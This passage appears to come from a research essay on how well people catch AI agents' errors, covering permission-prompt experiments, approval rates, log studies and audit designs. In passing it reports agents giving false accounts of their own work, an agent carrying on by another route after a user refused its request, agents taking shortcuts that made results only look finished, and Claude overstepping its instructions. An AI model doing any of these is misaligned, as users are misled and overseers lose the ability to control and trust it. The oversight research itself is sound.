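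People whose task was to judge an agent's work caught about half of the errors in Microsoft's controlled trace study, in Kaufman and colleagues' study of assertions, and with the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the task was coding instead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hired 1,053 people through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, but no dangerous command ever ran. Only 143 people refused it, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%).

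Anthropic published this result to support making auto mode the default on several plans. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and that model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. The requests and participants also differed from those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so the gap between the two catch rates doesn't measure the effect of any one condition. But most differences between the laboratory and ordinary work would push the rates in this direction.

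### Conditions that probably raise the catch rate

Telling people to judge correctness has the best-documented effect on how many mistakes they catch. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, far more reviewers found the planted flaws when the researchers asked them to look for security problems. Few people who use an agent at work get such a reminder before each result.

Errors are also much more common in most experiments than in the work of a reliable agent, and people probably object more readily when they expect errors.

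Short sessions give boredom and habit little time to develop. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may reflect differences between people, because someone who clicks through prompts without reading reaches the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

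Most participants supervise one agent and have nothing else to do. The main exception is the first Magentic-UI study, which used three simultaneous tasks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail and found that 15 could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. A person who returns to many finished tasks has less time to check each one and remembers less clearly what they asked for.

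Participants in laboratory studies can often check an agent's work by redoing the task themselves, as many did in Microsoft's controlled study. This catches errors that no display shows, but it defeats the purpose of delegating. At work, people are likely to do it only when a result looks doubtful or matters a lot, and they can't redo a payment to check it.

### Conditions that probably lower it

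Participants seldom have anything to lose. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, and someone in a disposable environment might reasonably approve a command that would alarm them at work. The 13.6% catch rate could therefore be too low for developers who are protecting their own data. For small errands, laboratory studies may instead overstate how often people catch mistakes, because a researcher's presence encourages effort. Several of Microsoft's participants said they would check less carefully in everyday life.

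An unfamiliar interface also distracts people from the agent's work. Regular users know where to find a screenshot and which mistakes their agent tends to make. Practice may partly explain why people in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues corrected more silent defects in the second round. Over a longer period, regular users could also start approving the agent's work out of habit.

### Conditions whose effect depends on the error

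When researchers choose the task, participants lack some of the knowledge they would use to spot mistakes in a task of their own. For example, a participant buying aquarium passes for an imaginary family has to guess whether the family lives in Washington State, which a real family would know. As a result, participants catch fewer of the errors about what the user wants.

The choice of task may raise the rate at which participants catch factual errors, because researchers prefer questions with one agreed answer and evidence that participants can find. Natural errors don't always meet these conditions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from research benchmarks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In many of the others, a reviewer might have had to look outside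 the record.

Recruiting from one firm or university can make people seem better or worse at catching mistakes, depending on whom the participants are meant to represent. The participants in Microsoft's study worked at a technology company and had used agents before, so they probably caught more mistakes than the general public would. Students may catch fewer bugs than professional developers, as beginners in the coding study corrected fewer silent defects than advanced programmers did.

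Older agents made more mistakes, and probably more obvious ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed complaints in 20,574 recorded coding sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of problems involving faulty code fell, while the share involving agents' false reports about their own work rose. If false reports are harder to notice than broken code, experiments with older agents overstate how often people catch current agents' mistakes.

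A scripted agent that only replays a fixed run can't answer questions, so users lose one way of exposing an error. Researchers may also plant errors in unrealistic places. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered early, 18% of the way through, and shaped much of what followed. A planted error that affects a single late step leaves fewer traces, but the user also has less to search through.

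More of these conditions raise the catch rate than lower it, so laboratory rates are probably higher than those in routine work with a reliable agent. They could still be lower than the rates for experts checking something important in their own field.

### How people check agents at work

The way people ordinarily check an agent's work can differ greatly from what participants are instructed to do in experiments. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who describe earlier controlled studies of oversight as mostly artificial verification tasks, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They split jobs into small pieces, let the agent finish each one and then reviewed the result.

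The developers took four shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They took its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if the two agents agreed.

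Each of these shortcuts saves time but misses a kind of error that experiments have planted or observed. The silent defects in the coding study passed the tests. In Microsoft's trace studies, a sensible plan led people to accept wrong answers. Two agents can also misinterpret a task in the same way, especially if both receive the same ambiguous request.

The developers used the shortcuts for only some of their work. One, who worked on software that other teams depended on, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A laboratory task falls somewhere between these cases, and participants have to guess how carefully to check it. Careful developers also felt they had to review everything again whenever an agent fixed something, because the fix might have changed other parts of the code, whereas most experiments end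 after one review.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were regular users with generous resources. The interviews are good evidence that these shortcuts exist, but they don't measure how many errors developers miss when they use them.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on routine research tasks. It argues that timely intervention depends on knowing what the agent can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, and having real control over them. A pause button doesn't help much if the user can't tell when to press it. The organisation also has to give the user time, training and the authority to act.

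Experiments provide several of these conditions but don't measure them. A participant has an hour set aside, permission to reject anything, and no manager waiting for the result. Yet even the scientists in this laboratory, whose job was to evaluate agents, didn't watch the agents continuously. They ran prepared tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards. Closer review sometimes showed that an agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data to produce a result that looked finished.

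Many organisations depend on people to check agents' work. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents. They analysed 86 systems in pilot or full use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to verify outputs (95% confidence interval about 57% to 86%). Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten. Short runs reviewed by specialists may be easier to check than the long web tasks in many experiments, but the survey did not measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

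### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and suggests that many users approve by reflex. This may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If b is the share of requests that are bad, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

refusal rate = b × H + (1 − b) × F

Usage data give only the refusal rate. Suppose users refuse 30 of 1,000 requests:

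| Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

All four cases have a 97% approval rate. If more than 3% of requests were bad, users must have missed some of them. Otherwise, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post from 2026, gave the rate as 93%. Since then, users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it can be a way to ask for changes.

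The experiment with a planted command provides the catch rate that usage data lack. Claude Code's users refuse at most about 3% of safe prompts, assuming nearly all their prompts are safe. If the testers in the experiment also refused about 3% of safe prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That c is roughly twice the highest value calculated for the experiments in which half the items were wrong. Signal detection theory predicts a higher c when errors are rare, but people who approve without reading would produce a similar result. The calculation is rough because it takes the catch rate from the testers and the refusal rate from Claude Code's users.

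Approval rates also leave out every action that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Among 290 reports of trouble with agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, so nobody had a chance to catch the error at a prompt. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do.

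Logged approvals and refusals may not show whether a person trusted the agent or stopped it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Those refusals would appear in the log as successful interventions.

Interruption rates are also hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same study, jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may interrupt more because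 they are better at noticing trouble, because they set harder tasks on which the agent makes more mistakes, or because automatic approval removes the prompts where they could have refused an action.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The results show that harmful actions get past human approval, but the catch rate can't be calculated without a count of the harmful actions that people stopped.

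### Why logs miss unnoticed errors

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. They used a language model to search the logs for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. The search found 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

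This definition of an episode excludes errors that nobody noticed and errors that a developer fixed in the code without comment. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and the user complains about 40, quietly fixes 20 and misses 40. The user caught 60% of the errors, but the log contains only the 40 that drew complaints, so the catch rate in the log is 100%. If the user then becomes careless and both complaints and quiet fixes fall by half, the log contains only 20 errors and the agent seems to have improved.

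Tang and colleagues found that the rate of misalignment per user message fell over time. Agents probably improved, but these data can't rule out that users noticed a smaller share of the problems. False reports made up a rising share of the misalignment, but this may be because developers became better at recognising them.

In 91% of the study's episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer had objected. This isn't good evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because the method selected episodes in which a developer objected. Only 9% of all episodes had a visible resolution. In the rest, it is unclear from the log whether anyone fixed the problem.

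The logs are more informative about when people object. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of one of their two datasets in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. This agrees with the interviews, in which developers said they mostly reviewed finished work. An experiment that measures only interventions during a run would therefore miss many of developers' corrections.

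Even a company with access to its own employees' sessions has trouble collecting bad requests. To test the automated reviewer in auto mode, Anthropic assembled only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The reviewer missed 17% of these, but its miss rate on actions that no one noticed is unknown.

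### Planting errors in real work

Researchers could measure a catch rate in real use by planting errors in the everyday work of people who have agreed to it. Anthropic's experiment shows how to do this safely with permission prompts. The software changes the text the user sees, records their answer, and never runs the planted command.

If 300 developers took part for a month and each received four planted prompts among about 2,000 real ones, the 1,200 answers would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 14% to within about two percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because each person answers several times. Errors would remain rare, and participants would be protecting their own projects.

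Consent is the main difficulty, because people who know that some prompts are fake will probably look harder, at least at first. Researchers could wait several weeks after enrolment before planting anything, but participants might still remember. Worse, someone could mistake a real dangerous command for a test and approve it. Participants would need clear instructions to treat every prompt as real, and an immediate explanation after each planted one.

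Planting errors in an agent's finished work is riskier, because colleagues and customers who never agreed to take part might rely on a faulty file before anyone removes it. Natural errors tend to enter early and spread. Researchers can imitate them by planting an error early and leaving it in place, but they may then be unable to remove all its effects. To keep experiments safe, researchers will therefore mostly study errors that people can catch within minutes, and will learn little about those that surface weeks later.

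### Auditing what people accepted

Researchers can use a delayed audit to estimate how many errors users miss, without planting errors themselves. Experts later check a random sample of the outputs that users accepted. Researchers must also check the outputs that users rejected, to separate caught errors from false alarms.

Suppose users reject 300 of 10,000 outputs, and the audit finds that 200 of these were wrong. Experts then check 485 of the 9,700 accepted outputs and find ten errors, which implies about 200 errors among all accepted outputs. Users therefore caught an estimated 200 of 400 errors, or 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65% because the estimate of missed errors is based on only ten errors in the sample.

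Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a model to score its confidence in each output. They send the low-confidence outputs to experts and also recheck a random sample of the high-confidence ones. To estimate how often people catch mistakes, they would have to recheck a sample of the outputs that people had accepted.

Auditors can miss errors too, often for the same reasons as users. If they found only half of the errors in the accepted outputs, the true catch rate in the example would be 33%, not 50%. Auditors need the full log because agents' final reports leave out most of their actions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. They also need a saved copy of what the agent saw, because websites and prices change. They may also have to ask users which results they would have considered good enough.

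The records can be sensitive. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Auditors who find a harmful mistake also have a duty to report it, even if the warning makes users more careful and changes what the study measures. Some errors need to be caught before the audit, so researchers would have to check payments or medical decisions promptly and accept a less natural experiment.

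### Following people for weeks

Either method would be more informative if it followed the same people for several weeks. Comparing new users with experienced ones can't show how checking changes over time, because people who have completed 750 sessions differ from those who gave up after ten. A longer study could show whether users learn their agent's weaknesses or stop reading its prompts. Researchers could also vary how often planted errors occur and measure how quickly people adjust.

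If the least careful participants dropped out first, the results of a study lasting weeks would be distorted. Recording people for weeks also exposes far more of their work than an hour in a laboratory does, which increases the risk of workplace surveillance. Researchers could reduce this risk by withholding individual results from managers and letting participants delete sessions.

The agent may change during a study. Researchers can keep the old version for consistency, which leaves participants with an outdated tool, or allow updates, which makes it hard to separate changes in the users from changes in the software. A study of Claude Code's permission prompts that began in July 2026 would have faced this problem in August, when new sessions on several plans began to use auto mode by default and most of the prompts disappeared.
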